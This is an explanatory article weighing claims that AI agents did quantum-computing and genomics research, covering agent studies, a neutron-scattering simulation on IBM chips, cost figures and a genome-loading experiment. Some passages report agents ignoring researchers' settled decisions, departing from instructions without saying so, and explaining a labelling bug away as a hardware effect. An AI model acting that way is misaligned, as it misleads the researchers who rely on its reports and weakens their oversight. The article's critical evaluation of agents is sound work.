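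The second project started from a theoretical paper by Guo and colleagues about atoms in a triangular grid. The paper predicted three ordered phases, with one third, one half or two thirds of the atoms excited, but did not propose a way to make them on a quantum processor. The agent began well by working out which phases the machine could produce. Each phase needs a certain ratio of the laser's detuning (how far its frequency is from the atoms' natural one) to the strength of the drive, and on this machine the detuning could not exceed 10 MHz. The agent judged the first phase feasible, because its ratio of 1.22 allows the full drive of 2 MHz. It judged the second marginal, because a ratio of 9.5 limits the drive to about 1 MHz, and the third infeasible, because a ratio of 17.8 limits it to less than 0.6 MHz, which is too slow for atoms that soon lose their quantum state.

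Then it chose the wrong thing to measure. To detect the first phase, it used the mean magnetisation, which in effect measures the fraction of atoms that are excited. But a disordered state can also have one third of its atoms excited, so identifying the phase depends on where those atoms are.

A grid of nine atoms shows the problem. The triangular grid divides into three interlocking sets of three atoms, and in the ordered phase all the excited atoms belong to the same set. The correct measure, the staggered magnetisation, represents each excited atom as an arrow whose direction depends on its set, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. The staggered magnetisation is the sum of these arrows divided by three, the number of excited atoms in perfect order. If all three excited atoms are in one set, the arrows line up and the result is 1, whereas if there is one in each set, they cancel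 and the result is 0, even though the mean magnetisation is the same in both cases.

Averaging the arrows over many runs of the machine can also hide the order. The atoms can order themselves on any of the three sets, and the set varies from run to run, so the arrows cancel in the average even when every run is perfectly ordered. One has to take the length of the total arrow in each run first, then average the lengths.

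The agent kept only two of the source paper's four measures and missed the argument about how grid size affects the result. Correcting the experiment took 43 exchanges with the researcher, compared with three messages for the first project. The final data, from grids of 49 and 100 atoms, clearly showed the first phase, but at about half the theoretical strength. Dalyac and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the small grids, imperfect preparation and noise.

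They attribute the mistake to the agent's tendency to settle for the nearest manageable task, which here meant using the measure that was easiest to compute. Nothing crashed and the data looked reasonable, so only someone who knew the physics could have noticed the mistake. The contrast between the two projects also fits the evidence on reproducing finished research, since the first had published measurements to match and the second had none.

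The third project came from a patent for colouring graphs, a standard problem in scheduling. The task is to give every point in a network a colour so that no two connected points share one. A processor made of atoms can help because an excited atom keeps its neighbours unexcited, so the excited atoms mark a set of unconnected points. Each set gets one colour and is removed, and the process repeats with the remaining points.

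Here a labelling bug affected the results, the agent attributed them to a physical effect in the hardware, and an expert had to find the real cause. Such a bug can be hard to distinguish from a physical effect. If a program assigns measurements to the wrong points, for instance, connected points will sometimes appear to be excited together, much as they would on a noisy machine. A fluent explanation of the noise is then more harmful than an error message, because it gives people a reason to stop looking for the bug.

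The failures in the Haiqu and Pasqal studies differ in kind. In the Haiqu study, Sonnet 5 ignored decisions the researchers had already made, and locked tests are a good remedy for that. The Pasqal agent was free to choose what to measure and chose badly. Simulation could not catch the mistake, because the ideal and noisy simulations both calculated the wrong quantity and could still agree. The tests in QAOS would not catch it either, because they come from the approved plan. If the plan named the wrong measure, the tests would make every later agent use it.

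In that case, the only safeguard is the person who approves the plan. QAOS is most valuable to an expert, who will approve a good plan and then benefit from having it enforced. A newcomer may approve a bad one, which is another problem for Maksymenko's claim about newcomers.

### Separating the model from the software

A group at the University of Toronto has taken nearly the opposite approach to Haiqu. *EL AGENTE CUÁNTICO* (Gustin, Mantilla Calderón et al., 2026) describes the group's system, which simulates quantum physics on ordinary computers and has deliberately little structure. It has one agent for each of several scientific software packages and a central agent that coordinates the others. The agents look up the manuals when they need them and decide for themselves how to proceed. Gustin and colleagues think elaborate workflows make agents more likely to fail on unusual questions.

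They ran five standard tasks ten times each, and human experts marked the results out of 100. The average scores for the tasks ranged from 97 to 100. In one of the 50 runs, the agent calculated the wrong component of a spin, and the marker still gave it 70 because the rest of the simulation was sound. In a research project, that mistake would have produced a wrong result without any warning.

These scores look much better than those of plain Sonnet 5 on the proton problem, but the tasks were shorter and closer to textbook exercises. Some of the Toronto prompts also leave little to decide. The prompt for one demonstration, a simulation of a chain of spins, specifies the number of spins, the time step, the number of cycles and the strength of the disorder, so it already contains much of the scientist's contribution. The software packages contributed too, since Gustin and colleagues found that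 the agents worked reliably with clear documentation and had to use trial and error without it.

The same laboratory has come closer to a controlled experiment. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *EL AGENTE FORJADOR*, tested five models, each in a coding harness, on 24 tasks in quantum chemistry and quantum dynamics. Each model worked in three ways. In the first it wrote its own code, and an automatic evaluator sent back unfinished work. In the second it also built and tested a set of reusable tools before starting each task. In the third it received tools that Claude Opus 4.6 had already built. With three repetitions, this came to 1,080 runs. The average scores on the chemistry tasks, which were the harder group, were as follows:

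| Model | No added tools | Tools it built itself | Tools built by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.5% | 65.7% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 77.1% | 83.2% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.3% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.4% | 86.6% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.2% | 85.4% | 84.4% |

Without added tools, the best and worst models were almost 23 points apart. When they all used the tools that Opus built, the gap fell to about six. The tools greatly helped Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, but hardly helped Sonnet 4.6. On the quantum dynamics tasks, where most models scored above 85% without them, the tools raised the average by only about two points.

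The third column overstates the software's contribution, however. Opus built the shared tools while working through the same tasks that Zhang and colleagues then used for scoring, so the tools were already suited to the test. The tools also contain some of Opus's knowledge of chemistry, so when Kimi improves by using them, part of the improvement comes from Opus, the stronger model.

How much the harness adds depends on the task, so these results do not give fixed percentages for the model and the harness. A capable model gains little from extra tools on a short task with clear criteria. It can gain a lot on a long one if the harness preserves something the model would otherwise lose, as GPT-6 Astra did when its harness kept its earlier reasoning. QAOS is designed for long projects, so it may well help Sonnet 5 more than Zhang and colleagues' tools helped Sonnet 4.6, but five baseline runs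 are too few to measure how much more.

### Supervision or a missing ability

One can read this as evidence against AGI, because if an expert has to choose what to measure, approve the plan and notice that a supposed physical effect is a programming bug, the general competence belongs to the human and the machine together. Haiqu's own paper supports this reading. In it, the company argues that applied quantum research is too broad and complex for "generic AI systems", which is why it built eight stages of planning, criticism and approval around one. That position is compatible with Maksymenko's remark to his team only because he used the word "weak".

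The opposite reading is that science normally works this way. A doctoral student also receives a question from a supervisor, gets a plan approved and has other people check the code. Students choose the wrong measure too, and few supervisors would be surprised to need 43 exchanges to correct a difficult experiment. Human programmers invented test-driven development because they also make mistakes. On this reading, needing supervision does not rule out general intelligence, since most young scientists need it too.

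The comparison with students is a fair answer to anyone who demands complete independence, but it is weaker when it comes to disclosure. A student who decided to leave out the inner electrons would usually say so, and the supervisor could object. When an agent departs from its instructions without saying so, the supervisor has to check everything, including the parts that were supposed to be settled, which people accept with a new instrument but would not accept for long with a colleague.

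A student who has been corrected for confusing the number of excited atoms with their arrangement will also probably not do it again. A language model does not change between projects, so the software has to store the correction and supply it next time. Pasqal's workflow keeps the researcher's input for this purpose. That may be good enough in practice, as Brockman argued about written notes in general, but Dalyac and colleagues do not report whether it prevented similar mistakes.

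The nature of the help therefore matters more than the amount. People set goals and approve methods for every researcher, and an agent that needs this help could still be generally intelligent. Needing someone to check that it followed a plain instruction is different, because a competent adult can normally be trusted to follow one. Sonnet 5 failed to follow a plain instruction on the proton problem, though it was not the strongest model available and its prompt was poor. The wrong observable in the Pasqal study is a more forgivable mistake, and it came from stronger models.

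In the doctoral story, Maksymenko probably contributed more than his brief account suggests, since the problem, the method and the final judgement were all his. But the agent found something he had missed, and his supervision would explain that only if he had pointed it to the formula.

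## What the quantum experiments showed

Maksymenko also told Koetsier about work that, unlike the research in his doctoral story, requires a quantum computer. He said one of Haiqu's first demonstrations with AI was using it to create an algorithm that simulates how neutrons scatter off magnetic materials. He called the result "almost on par" with what he had done in academia some ten years earlier on the largest supercomputers. Haiqu says in its launch announcement that its system built the software for simulating one-dimensional magnets, and that the simulation reproduced features experimenters have seen in real ones.

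### Neutrons and a chain of spins

A neutron has a spin, so it acts as a tiny magnet. When a beam of neutrons passes through a magnetic crystal, some of them disturb the electron spins inside and leave with a different energy and direction. Experimenters count how many neutrons give up each amount of energy and momentum. The resulting map, called the dynamical structure factor or the spectrum, shows which magnetic disturbances can occur in the material.

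The simplest magnet to compare with such a map is the Heisenberg chain, a row of spins in which each one interacts only with its two neighbours. Its energy is

*H* = *J* (**S**₁·**S**₂ + **S**₂·**S**₃ + **S**₃·**S**₄ + …),

where **S**₁ is the first spin, **S**₂ the second and so on, and *J* is the strength of the interaction. If *J* is positive, neighbours lower their energy by pointing in opposite directions. Two spins on their own do this best in the singlet, an antisymmetric state in which neither spin has a definite direction but the two are always opposite. A spin in the chain has two neighbours and cannot form a full singlet with both. The state of lowest energy, the ground state, is therefore a compromise in which the spins are entangled along the whole chain.

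The crystal KCuF₃, potassium copper fluoride, contains chains of copper ions that behave this way. The coupling between chains is only 2.7% as strong as the coupling along them, so physicists can treat each chain as nearly isolated. Such chains also suit a quantum computer because one qubit can directly represent one spin, a point Arnab Banerjee of Purdue University makes in IBM Research's *Quantum computers take a step into real materials science*.

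### The simulation step by step

Haiqu has not described its own program in detail, but Banerjee and others published a full account of the same kind of simulation in March 2026. Lee, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking quantum simulation with neutron-scattering experiments*, used up to 50 qubits. Their team came from IBM, Purdue, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and several other institutions. A tutorial based on their work, IBM Quantum's *Simulate neutron scattering in quantum materials with quantum circuits*, explains the method, which has five steps:

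1. **Prepare the ground state.** The program joins the 50 qubits into 25 singlet pairs, then applies layers of gates (basic operations on one or two qubits) that spread the entanglement along the chain. An ordinary computer works out the gate settings beforehand.
2. **Flip a spin.** A gate acts on one spin at the centre of the chain to imitate the kick from a neutron. Physicists loosely call this a flip, though the gate actually turns the spin by 90 degrees.
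3. **Evolve in small time steps.** The qubits now have to interact as the spins in the crystal do. The computer cannot apply every interaction at once, because each spin belongs to two pairs. It applies the interaction briefly to alternate pairs, then to the pairs in between, and repeats. The shorter the steps, the smaller the error.
4. **Measure each qubit.** A measurement gives only "up" or "down" and destroys the state, so the computer repeats the whole sequence many times to find each spin's average. It then runs a longer program to find the averages one time step later. Lee and colleagues used 20 time steps, with 128,000 repetitions for each.
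5. **Fourier-transform the results.** The measurements form a table of 50 spins at 20 moments. A Fourier transform breaks a signal into waves. Applied across time, it gives the energies of the disturbances, and applied along the chain, it gives their momenta. Together these make up the spectrum.

A chain of only two spins shows why this works. The singlet has energy −3*J*/4, and the three symmetric states have energy *J*/4, so the gap between them is *J*. The gate in the second step turns the singlet into an equal combination of the singlet and one symmetric state. These two parts then drift out of step at a rate set by the energy gap. If up counts as +1 and down as −1, the average readings of the two spins after a time *t* are

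−sin(*Jt*) and +sin(*Jt*),

in units where energy and frequency are the same. The Fourier transform over time therefore finds a single frequency, *J*, which is exactly the energy a neutron would have to give up to excite the pair. The two readings always have opposite signs, so they cancel if added and reinforce each other if subtracted. Adding them corresponds to momentum 0 and subtracting them to momentum π, so the whole signal appears at π. A chain of 50 spins has a great many energy gaps, and its signal is a sum of many such waves.

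### The two-spinon continuum

A simplified picture of the chain has spins that alternate between up and down. Flipping the fourth spin gives the second row below:

↑ ↓ ↑ ↓ ↑ ↓ ↑ ↓

↑ ↓ ↑ ↑ ↑ ↓ ↑ ↓

↑ ↓ ↑ ↑ ↓ ↑ ↑ ↓

The flip creates two faults, places where neighbours point the same way. The interaction between neighbours can make two spins swap places, as the fifth and sixth have done in the third row. This swap moves one fault two places to the right and leaves the other where it was. The faults, which physicists call spinons, travel independently, and each carries half of the change in spin that the flip produced. The real ground state is more complicated than a row of alternating arrows, but a disturbance in it splits in the same way.

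In most magnets, a flipped spin spreads as a single wave that has one energy for each momentum, so the spectrum shows a sharp line. Two spinons can divide a given momentum between them in many ways, and each division has its own energy. The spectrum therefore shows a broad band, the two-spinon continuum. A single spinon with momentum *k* has energy (π/2) *J* sin *k*. For a total momentum *q* between 0 and π, the energy of the pair lies between

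(π/2) *J* sin *q* and π*J* sin(*q*/2).

The lower limit applies when one spinon carries all the momentum, and the upper limit applies when the two spinons share it equally. The band runs from 1.57*J* to 2.22*J* at *q* = π/2 and from zero to 3.14*J* at *q* = π.

The band is a good check because physicists know its shape exactly and almost any mistake would distort it. IBM Quantum calls it a "stringent end-to-end benchmark", since it tests the ground state, the disturbance, the time steps and the measurements together. For instance, a program that failed to reproduce the splitting of the disturbance would produce a line instead of a band. The check cannot show that a quantum computer was needed to find the answer. Banerjee's team deliberately began with a case that had known experimental data before trying problems that classical computers cannot solve, according to The New Quantum Era, a podcast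 that interviewed him.

### How close the quantum computer came

Lee and colleagues ran the simulation on 50 qubits of a 156-qubit IBM chip and compared it with older neutron measurements of KCuF₃ from the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in Britain. The quantum computer reproduced the band. The uncertainty in the position of the main peak was below 10% of the peak's width at *q* = π and 20–30% at *q* = π/2, where the peak is much narrower. Allen Scheie, a co-author at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told IBM (2026) that it was the best match he had seen between experimental data and a qubit simulation.

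Lee and colleagues also scored their results against a noiseless classical simulation, using a measure of image similarity on which 1 means identical:

| Where the simulation ran | Typical error per two-qubit gate | Score for the raw signal | Score for the spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer, with the same shortcuts as the quantum program | none | 0.859 | 0.990 |
| ibm_kingston | 0.19% | 0.626 | 0.845 |
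| ibm_pittsburgh | 0.18% | 0.658 | 0.877 |
| ibm_boston | 0.11% | 0.705 | 0.900 |

The spectrum scores much better than the signal it is derived from because noise mostly weakens the signal at later times. The waves die away too soon, which blurs their frequencies but barely shifts them. This blurring can also make a result look more accurate than it is. The main part of the band contains about 48% of the total intensity in the crystal, compared with 58.9% in the noiseless simulation and about 50% in the quantum computer's result, but Lee and colleagues attribute the quantum computer's closer figure to noise.

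Ordinary computers found the ground state, set the gates that prepare it and compressed the first ten time steps into a shorter program. In IBM Quantum's tutorial, these tasks take about six hours, compared with an estimated 13 minutes for the run on the quantum processor.

Matrix product states, the technique that the ordinary computers use for this, can also do the whole simulation. A complete description of 50 spins takes 2⁵⁰ numbers, about a million billion. But the entanglement in a chain is mostly local, so the technique can leave out nearly all of those numbers. At the settings Lee and colleagues used, it needs at most about 1.6 million, which fit easily on a laptop. The quantum result is therefore impressive as a test of the machine, but ordinary computers still do better on simulations like this one.

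Maksymenko's comparison with supercomputers is hard to assess for the same reason. He may have been thinking of magnets he had studied before that are harder to simulate, but Haiqu's announcement mentions only one-dimensional magnets and gives no accuracy score.

### Thirteen minutes and two minutes

According to dev.ua, Maksymenko said that in a run of his own in May he reconstructed a neutron-scattering spectrum on a quantum processor, using "40 cycles of over 14,000 total operations". The run took less than two minutes, within the free cloud allowance that students typically get. That appears to be more than six times as fast as IBM's estimate of 13 minutes.

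The published figures are not enough to compare the two runs. "Cycles" could mean time steps, or it could be a loose translation of "circuits", the usual word for quantum programs. If Maksymenko ran 40 separate circuits, they averaged about 350 operations each, while the longest circuit that Lee and colleagues ran for KCuF₃ had 2,574 two-qubit gates. If he ran one circuit with 40 time steps, it had twice as many steps as their longest one for that crystal. He also did not say how many qubits he used.

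The number of measurements probably matters most. IBM's version runs 20 circuits 128,000 times each, making 2.56 million measurements in 13 minutes. That is about 3,300 a second, and the longer runs by Lee and colleagues imply a similar rate. At this rate, two minutes would allow about 390,000 measurements, or nearly 10,000 for each of 40 circuits. The random error in each spin's average would be about 0.01, compared with 0.003 in IBM's version, on a scale from −1 to +1. That might still give a recognisable spectrum.

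Maksymenko could therefore have finished in two minutes just by measuring less. That would be sensible for a student with a small budget, but it wouldn't show that Haiqu's software is six times better. He would have to produce an equally accurate spectrum of the same chain in less time to show that.

Haiqu's agents could have read IBM's paper, which describes every step of the method. IBM announced the study in late March, and Haiqu launched its system on 6 May. The agents could also have read the 2020 paper by Baez and colleagues, from which Lee and colleagues took the measurement method. They could not have copied the code in IBM's tutorial, because it contains computer logs from late June. When Maksymenko says AI created the algorithm, he may mean that it wrote a working version of a published one.

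### From $30,000 to $25

The most dramatic number in Haiqu's launch announcement is about a different experiment. Haiqu says that a molecular dynamics simulation, which follows how a molecule changes over time, had previously taken more than nine hours and cost $30,000. The company reproduced it on a quantum system in roughly 30 seconds for about $25. The price per second hardly changed:

- before: $30,000 ÷ 32,400 seconds = about $0.93 a second
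- after: $25 ÷ 30 seconds = about $0.83 a second

Machine time fell by a factor of 1,080 and the cost by a factor of 1,200, so nearly all the saving came from using less machine time. The small difference in hourly price may not be real, because Haiqu says the original run lasted "more than" nine hours, and if it lasted ten, the two hourly prices are identical.

Haiqu credits "optimizing execution", which is different from making an agent more intelligent. Execution can improve a great deal without any human or AI having a new scientific idea. For example, if each two-qubit gate has a 0.1% chance of ruining a run, only about 8% of runs are intact after 2,500 gates, and the signal is correspondingly weak. If software shortens the program to 1,250 gates, about 29% survive. The number of measurements needed rises with the inverse square of the signal's strength, so the shorter program needs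 only about a twelfth as many for the same precision. Combined with a less wasteful choice of measurements and shorter waits between jobs, this could produce a thousandfold saving, especially if the original program was inefficient.

The significance of the saving therefore depends on what Haiqu compared its result with. The announcement does not identify the molecule, the machine or any earlier study, or give the accuracy of either result. The saving is remarkable if Haiqu ran the same problem on the same machine with and without its software. But if it compared an efficient modern run with a wasteful older one, much of the saving could come from newer hardware or fewer measurements. Quantum Computing Report describes the figures as results of internal tests, but says such a simulation "typically" cost $30,000, which presents the price of one run as the usual price. The October paper by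 Dulal and colleagues does not provide the baseline, because they studied a different chemistry problem and did not run it on quantum hardware.

The fall from $30,000 to $25 is also a comparison between two quantum runs, so it shows only that quantum computing has become less expensive. Maksymenko told Koetsier that simulating the dynamics of a small molecule is easier and more natural on a quantum computer, and takes less time and energy, but he gave no figures for an ordinary computer. Ordinary computers can simulate many small molecules cheaply, so a quantum computer could still be the more expensive way to get the answer.

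If the saving is real and applies to other problems, it would be valuable to researchers. A recent protein study described by IBM used up to 94 qubits, 9,200 circuits and more than 100 hours of running time. At the rates implied by Haiqu's figures, 100 hours would cost at least $300,000. Even a tenfold reduction would let many more laboratories afford such work.

A physicist who submitted the same program through Haiqu's lower-level code, without an agent, would presumably also pay $25. The saving would be evidence about AI if an agent had discovered the optimisation itself. Maksymenko says agents sometimes find unintended uses for the code, but Haiqu has not said this happened in the molecular simulation.

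### Useful problems near "quantum supremacy"

A quantum computer achieves quantum supremacy when it does something no classical computer can do in a reasonable time, even if the task is useless. Google announced the best-known example in 2019, when its Sycamore chip sampled the outputs of random circuits. Quantum utility means getting useful results from today's noisy machines.

Maksymenko thinks quantum supremacy can lead to utility. He told Koetsier that the supremacy experiments found at least one narrow point where a quantum computer beats classical ones, though on a problem chosen and tuned for that purpose. He expects other problems of similar difficulty to lie close to that point, and thinks some of them may be useful. He says there are many such points, and that the promising region is around 100 to 200 physical qubits. He does not claim that every industrial problem is within reach,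 and says today's quantum machines are level with the biggest classical computers or slightly behind them.

*Fermionic dynamics on a trapped-ion quantum computer beyond exact classical simulation* (2025), by a team from the companies Phasecraft and Quantinuum, fits this argument. It reports a simulation of fermions, the class of particles that includes electrons. How electrons move and interact is a real question about materials, so the simulation is a step from an artificial problem towards a useful one. However, "beyond exact classical simulation" does not rule out a good approximation by a classical computer, and the team ran several approximate methods for comparison.

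The main objection is that classical simulation keeps catching up with quantum experiments. The blogger amithagar, in *A Hamiltonian that was solved with a pencil in 1931*, recalls that a group in Beijing reproduced the Sycamore result on classical computers after about 15 months of work. His 2026 example is the KCuF₃ simulation, where classical methods were ahead from the start. Hans Bethe solved the Heisenberg chain by hand in 1931, and a laptop running matrix product states can reproduce the crystal's spectrum in an afternoon.

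His explanation weakens Maksymenko's argument more than the example does. Noise forces quantum programmers to use short circuits. These create limited entanglement, and classical methods work best on states with limited entanglement. So the problems a noisy quantum computer can solve tend to be ones a laptop can solve too. Random circuits are a partial exception because they build up entanglement very quickly and have no pattern for a classical program to exploit. Useful problems usually do have patterns, so moving from a supremacy experiment towards a useful problem may also make the task easier for classical computers.

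amithagar gets two details wrong. The experiment used 50 qubits of a 156-qubit chip, not 127 qubits, and the scores of 0.990 and 0.900 measure similarity to a classical reference, not to the neutron data. A classical simulation was bound to do well by that standard. But the reference is also the more accurate solution of the model, so his conclusion still holds.

Both sides agree that two-dimensional materials would be a better test. The amount of data that matrix product states need can grow exponentially with the number of links broken by a cut through the material, which is one for a chain and ten for a ten-by-ten grid. amithagar concedes that the laptop method fails for many two-dimensional magnets. Abhinav Kandala of IBM expects that in higher dimensions quantum computers can predict things that are difficult for classical methods alone. The Quantum Insider's *IBM, Academic Partners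 Use Quantum Computer to Reproduce Key Material Properties* reports that the team plans to try higher dimensions.

Two-dimensional magnets are also harder for the quantum computer to simulate. Lee and colleagues estimate that each time step takes twice as many two-qubit gates per spin on a square grid as on a chain. Even on a chain, adding a weak coupling between second neighbours raised the longest circuit from 2,424 two-qubit gates to 4,908. Maksymenko may still be right that useful problems lie near the supremacy experiments, but simulating a one-dimensional magnet is poor evidence for this, because classical computers are well able to do it.

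### Which results bear on AGI

Some of these results would be the same if a human specialist had done the agent's part, so they are about quantum computing rather than AI. The $25 simulation would have cost the same and advertised Haiqu's software just as well. A spectrum would be just as accurate, since its accuracy depends mainly on the chip's error rates and the quality of the program. The search for useful problems near quantum supremacy is also about quantum computing, since it could succeed without AI or fail however intelligent the agents become.

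The neutron-scattering program would have been unremarkable from a human specialist, because Lee and colleagues had published the method weeks earlier. It is interesting only because an agent is supposed to have written it. If so, the agent turned a question about magnets into a sequence of gates that ran on a real quantum computer and produced recognisable physics. That would be evidence of the broad competence Maksymenko has in mind, and the claim is believable because Pasqal's agents did comparable work from published papers. Haiqu also says its system prepared simulations of an impurity in a metal "from scratch". How much either result adds to the case for AGI depends on what the agents were given and how often a physicist corrected them, and Haiqu has not disclosed either.

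The experiments also don't support Maksymenko's description of AI and quantum computing as self-accelerating, which would require each technology to improve the other. AI agents write programs for quantum computers, but the language models behind the agents run on ordinary chips, and none of the quantum results made a model more capable. For now, a quantum processor is another instrument an agent can operate, and an agent that did equally good work with a telescope would be just as strong a candidate for AGI.

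## The genome experiment and the limits built into AI models

Maksymenko's main evidence of breadth is the genome project. He had no background in genomics, but he asked Haiqu's agentic system to copy an experiment by an Oxford-led group. He gave the system the group's announcement and some freely downloadable genome data. He told Koetsier that the system guessed what the group had probably done "even without looking into the papers much". It then loaded a genome onto a quantum computer, and he made small changes to the genome and traced them.

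He didn't name the genome. Koetsier mentioned that he had also tried the genome of the COVID virus, and Maksymenko replied that he was "trying now to load this kind of data", so it is unclear whether that attempt worked.

### The original experiment

The group announced its result in April 2026. According to the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Genome loaded onto a quantum computer in world first*, the institute worked with the universities of Oxford, Cambridge and Melbourne and with Kyiv Academic University. They chose the hepatitis D virus, whose genome is only about 1,700 letters of RNA, a close relative of DNA. They encoded the genome in 117 qubits of a 156-qubit IBM processor.

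The money came from Quantum for Bio (Q4Bio), a 30-month, $50 million programme that the non-profit Wellcome Leap launched in 2023 to find out whether quantum computers could help with biology and health. The Oxford computer scientist Sergii Strelchuk led the team, one of six that reached the final phase. The University of Oxford's *Sergii Strelchuk contributes to world first in quantum computing and genomics* says the $2 million prize went to another finalist, the company Algorithmiq, for work on a light-activated cancer treatment. Wellcome Leap had also offered $5 million for a larger demonstration that beat the best classical methods, but nobody won it.

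The team's new contribution was putting a complete, real genome into a form that current hardware could run. James McCafferty of the Sanger Institute told IBM that this was at least ten times better than any earlier attempt to represent DNA on a quantum machine. The team had hoped for more. In August 2025, The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Computing Joins the Next Frontier in Genomics* gave the near-term target as PhiX174, a virus that infects bacteria and has a genome about three times as long.

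### How a genome fits into a few qubits

Strelchuk and others had already published a method, in Creevey, Hassan and colleagues (2025), *Scalable Quantum State Preparation for Encoding Genomic Data with Matrix Product States*. It pairs each position in the genome with the letter at that position. DNA has four letters, so two qubits are enough for the letter: A is 00, T is 01, G is 10 and C is 11. (RNA has U in place of T.) A sequence of four letters also needs two qubits for the position. The sequence GATC then becomes

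½ (|00⟩|10⟩ + |01⟩|00⟩ + |10⟩|01⟩ + |11⟩|11⟩).

Each term is a possible measurement result, with the position first and the letter second. The first term puts a G (10) at position 00, and the second puts an A (00) at position 01. The qubits hold all four terms at once, but a measurement gives only one of them, each with a probability of one quarter.

Each extra position qubit doubles the length of genome that fits. The genome of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID, has about 30,000 letters. Labeling that many positions takes 15 qubits, which can label up to 32,768, because 14 can label only 2¹⁴ = 16,384. With 2 more qubits for the letter, the whole genome needs 17 qubits. An ordinary computer would use about 60,000 bits.

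| Genome | Letters | Qubits for position + letter | Gates for a 75% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis D | about 1,700 | 11 + 2 = 13 | roughly 1,500–5,100, judging by a gene of similar length |
| PhiX174 | 5,386 | 13 + 2 = 15 | 11,610 |
| SARS-CoV-2 | about 30,000 | 15 + 2 = 17 | about 40,000 |

The gate counts are from Creevey and colleagues. A 75% match means even a perfect machine would produce a state that only partly agrees with the intended one.

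By this count the hepatitis D genome needs 13 qubits, but the team used 117. Strelchuk told IBM that they had partitioned the data and reduced the circuit's depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. No paper on the 117-qubit run has been found, but a rough calculation shows why partitioning would help. If the team cut the genome into 14 pieces of up to 128 letters, each piece would need 7 + 2 = 9 qubits, for a total of 126. The number of gates roughly doubles with each added qubit, so the circuit for one piece would be about a sixteenth as long as the circuit for the whole genome and much less exposed to noise, and all 14 could run side by side. But the pieces would no longer form a single superposition, so an algorithm could not search the whole genome at once.

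### Why a loaded genome is not yet a useful computation

Loading a genome into a few qubits can still take many gates. Even if only a quarter of the 40,000 gates for SARS-CoV-2 act on two qubits, and each of those has an error rate of 0.1%, only about one run in 22,000 would finish without an error. If Maksymenko did load that genome, he must have used a different encoding, a rougher approximation or only part of the sequence.

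Better programming can shorten the circuit only so far. *Quantum Computing for Genomics* (Maurizio and Mazzola, 2025), a review of the field, explains that genome data has too little structure to compress, so the number of loading steps must grow at least as fast as the number of letters. This undermines the best-known reason for loading a genome, which is to search it with a quantum method called Grover's algorithm. The algorithm can find an item in a list of *N* entries with about √*N* lookups instead of *N*, but that saving is lost if loading the list takes *N* steps.

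Maurizio and Mazzola also consider what would happen if somebody solved the loading problem. Ordinary software can find an exact 100-letter string in the human genome in less than a minute. Grover's algorithm would need roughly 60,000 lookups, so to match that time, each lookup could take no more than about a millisecond. They expect an error-corrected quantum computer to perform about 10,000 operations a second, which allows about ten operations per lookup, far too few. They see more hope in problems with little data but a huge number of possible answers, such as some kinds of genome assembly.

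Reading the genome back also takes a lot of computation, because each run yields only one position and its letter, chosen at random. Even a perfect machine would need about 14,000 runs on average to see every letter of hepatitis D at least once, and about 330,000 for SARS-CoV-2. Real machines also return wrong letters. *A new quantum technique tackles one of computing's biggest obstacles* (Udinmwen, November 2026) reported tests on IBM hardware that recovered up to 92.3% of protein sequences. If 7.7% of the letters in a hepatitis D genome came back wrong, that would be about 130 errors, enough to hide a single mutation.

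*Tessa* (2026) describes a similar experiment, which stored a 28-by-28 image of a cat on a quantum processor and read it back from 8,192 runs. The cat was recognisable, but noise had pushed the brightness values towards the middle of the range. A correction reduced the average error by about two-fifths, but it used facts about the original image, such as its lightest and darkest values. Someone using a quantum computer to find an unknown answer wouldn't have that information.

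### What tracing a mutation involves

Maksymenko did not say how he traced his changes. One method is to compare the quantum states before and after. For two sequences of *n* letters that differ in *d* places, Yakymenko, Chernyshev and colleagues (2026), in *RotorMap and Quantum Fingerprints of DNA Sequences via Rotary Position Embeddings*, give the overlap as

((*n* − *d*)/*n*)².

The overlap is the probability that a quantum test will mistake one sequence for the other. Changing one letter in 1,700 gives an overlap of 99.88%, so on a perfect machine the test would reveal the difference about once in 850 runs. On a noisy machine, errors would trigger the test far more often than the mutation would. He may instead have measured the state many times and looked at the position he had changed, which is easier but works only if the position is already known.

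Deleting a letter causes the opposite problem. If the first letter is deleted, every later one moves up a place. In a random sequence, about a quarter of the letters would still match by chance, so a single mutation reduces the overlap to (1/4)², or about 6%. Yakymenko and colleagues used a technique that language models use to track word order to design a different encoding, in which the overlap falls gradually as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions rises.

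### How much of the project he repeated

Koetsier suggested that Maksymenko had done three years of work in a couple of days, and Maksymenko said yes. What he described covers one part of the project. The University of Oxford lists four objectives that the team demonstrated on quantum hardware:

- encoding genetic data
- aligning sequences, which means finding where a fragment of DNA belongs in a longer genome
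- assembling pangenomes, which combine the genomes of many individuals
- building family trees of related organisms

Maksymenko repeated the first of these, and nothing he said suggests that he attempted the other three. Assembly alone led to further research, including *Nonvariational quantum optimisation approaches to pangenome-guided sequence assembly* (2026). Yakymenko and colleagues also turned their encoding into a program for ordinary computers that matches DNA fragments to a genome. In an early test, it matched about 96,000 fragments to the human genome in less than 40 seconds on one graphics chip, while a standard program took about 50 seconds with 80 processor threads.

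Even the encoding was easier the second time. According to the Sanger Institute's announcement, the team used a format that Lloyd Hollenberg of the University of Melbourne had suggested more than 25 years earlier. Creevey and colleagues had published circuits for it in 2025, and Maurizio and Mazzola explain it with a four-letter example. An agent that could search the web, or whose model had been trained on these papers, didn't have to guess much. Getting the circuit to run on real hardware was harder, and Strelchuk has said that this was the team's main challenge too.

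But Haiqu specialises in this kind of encoding, and Maksymenko said the agent used some of the platform's tools for it. Once the genome is represented as a string of four letters, most of the remaining work is quantum programming, in which he is an expert. The project was therefore closer to his field than "no background in genomics" suggests.

The biology would matter more if he tried to interpret the results. The hepatitis D genome is a closed loop, according to Live Science's *In a first, scientists translated an entire viral genome*, so it has no natural first letter. Two files of the same genome that start at different points on the loop would look very different in the simple encoding, just as two sequences do when one has a deletion. A virologist would probably check for this, but a newcomer might mistake the mismatch for a real difference.

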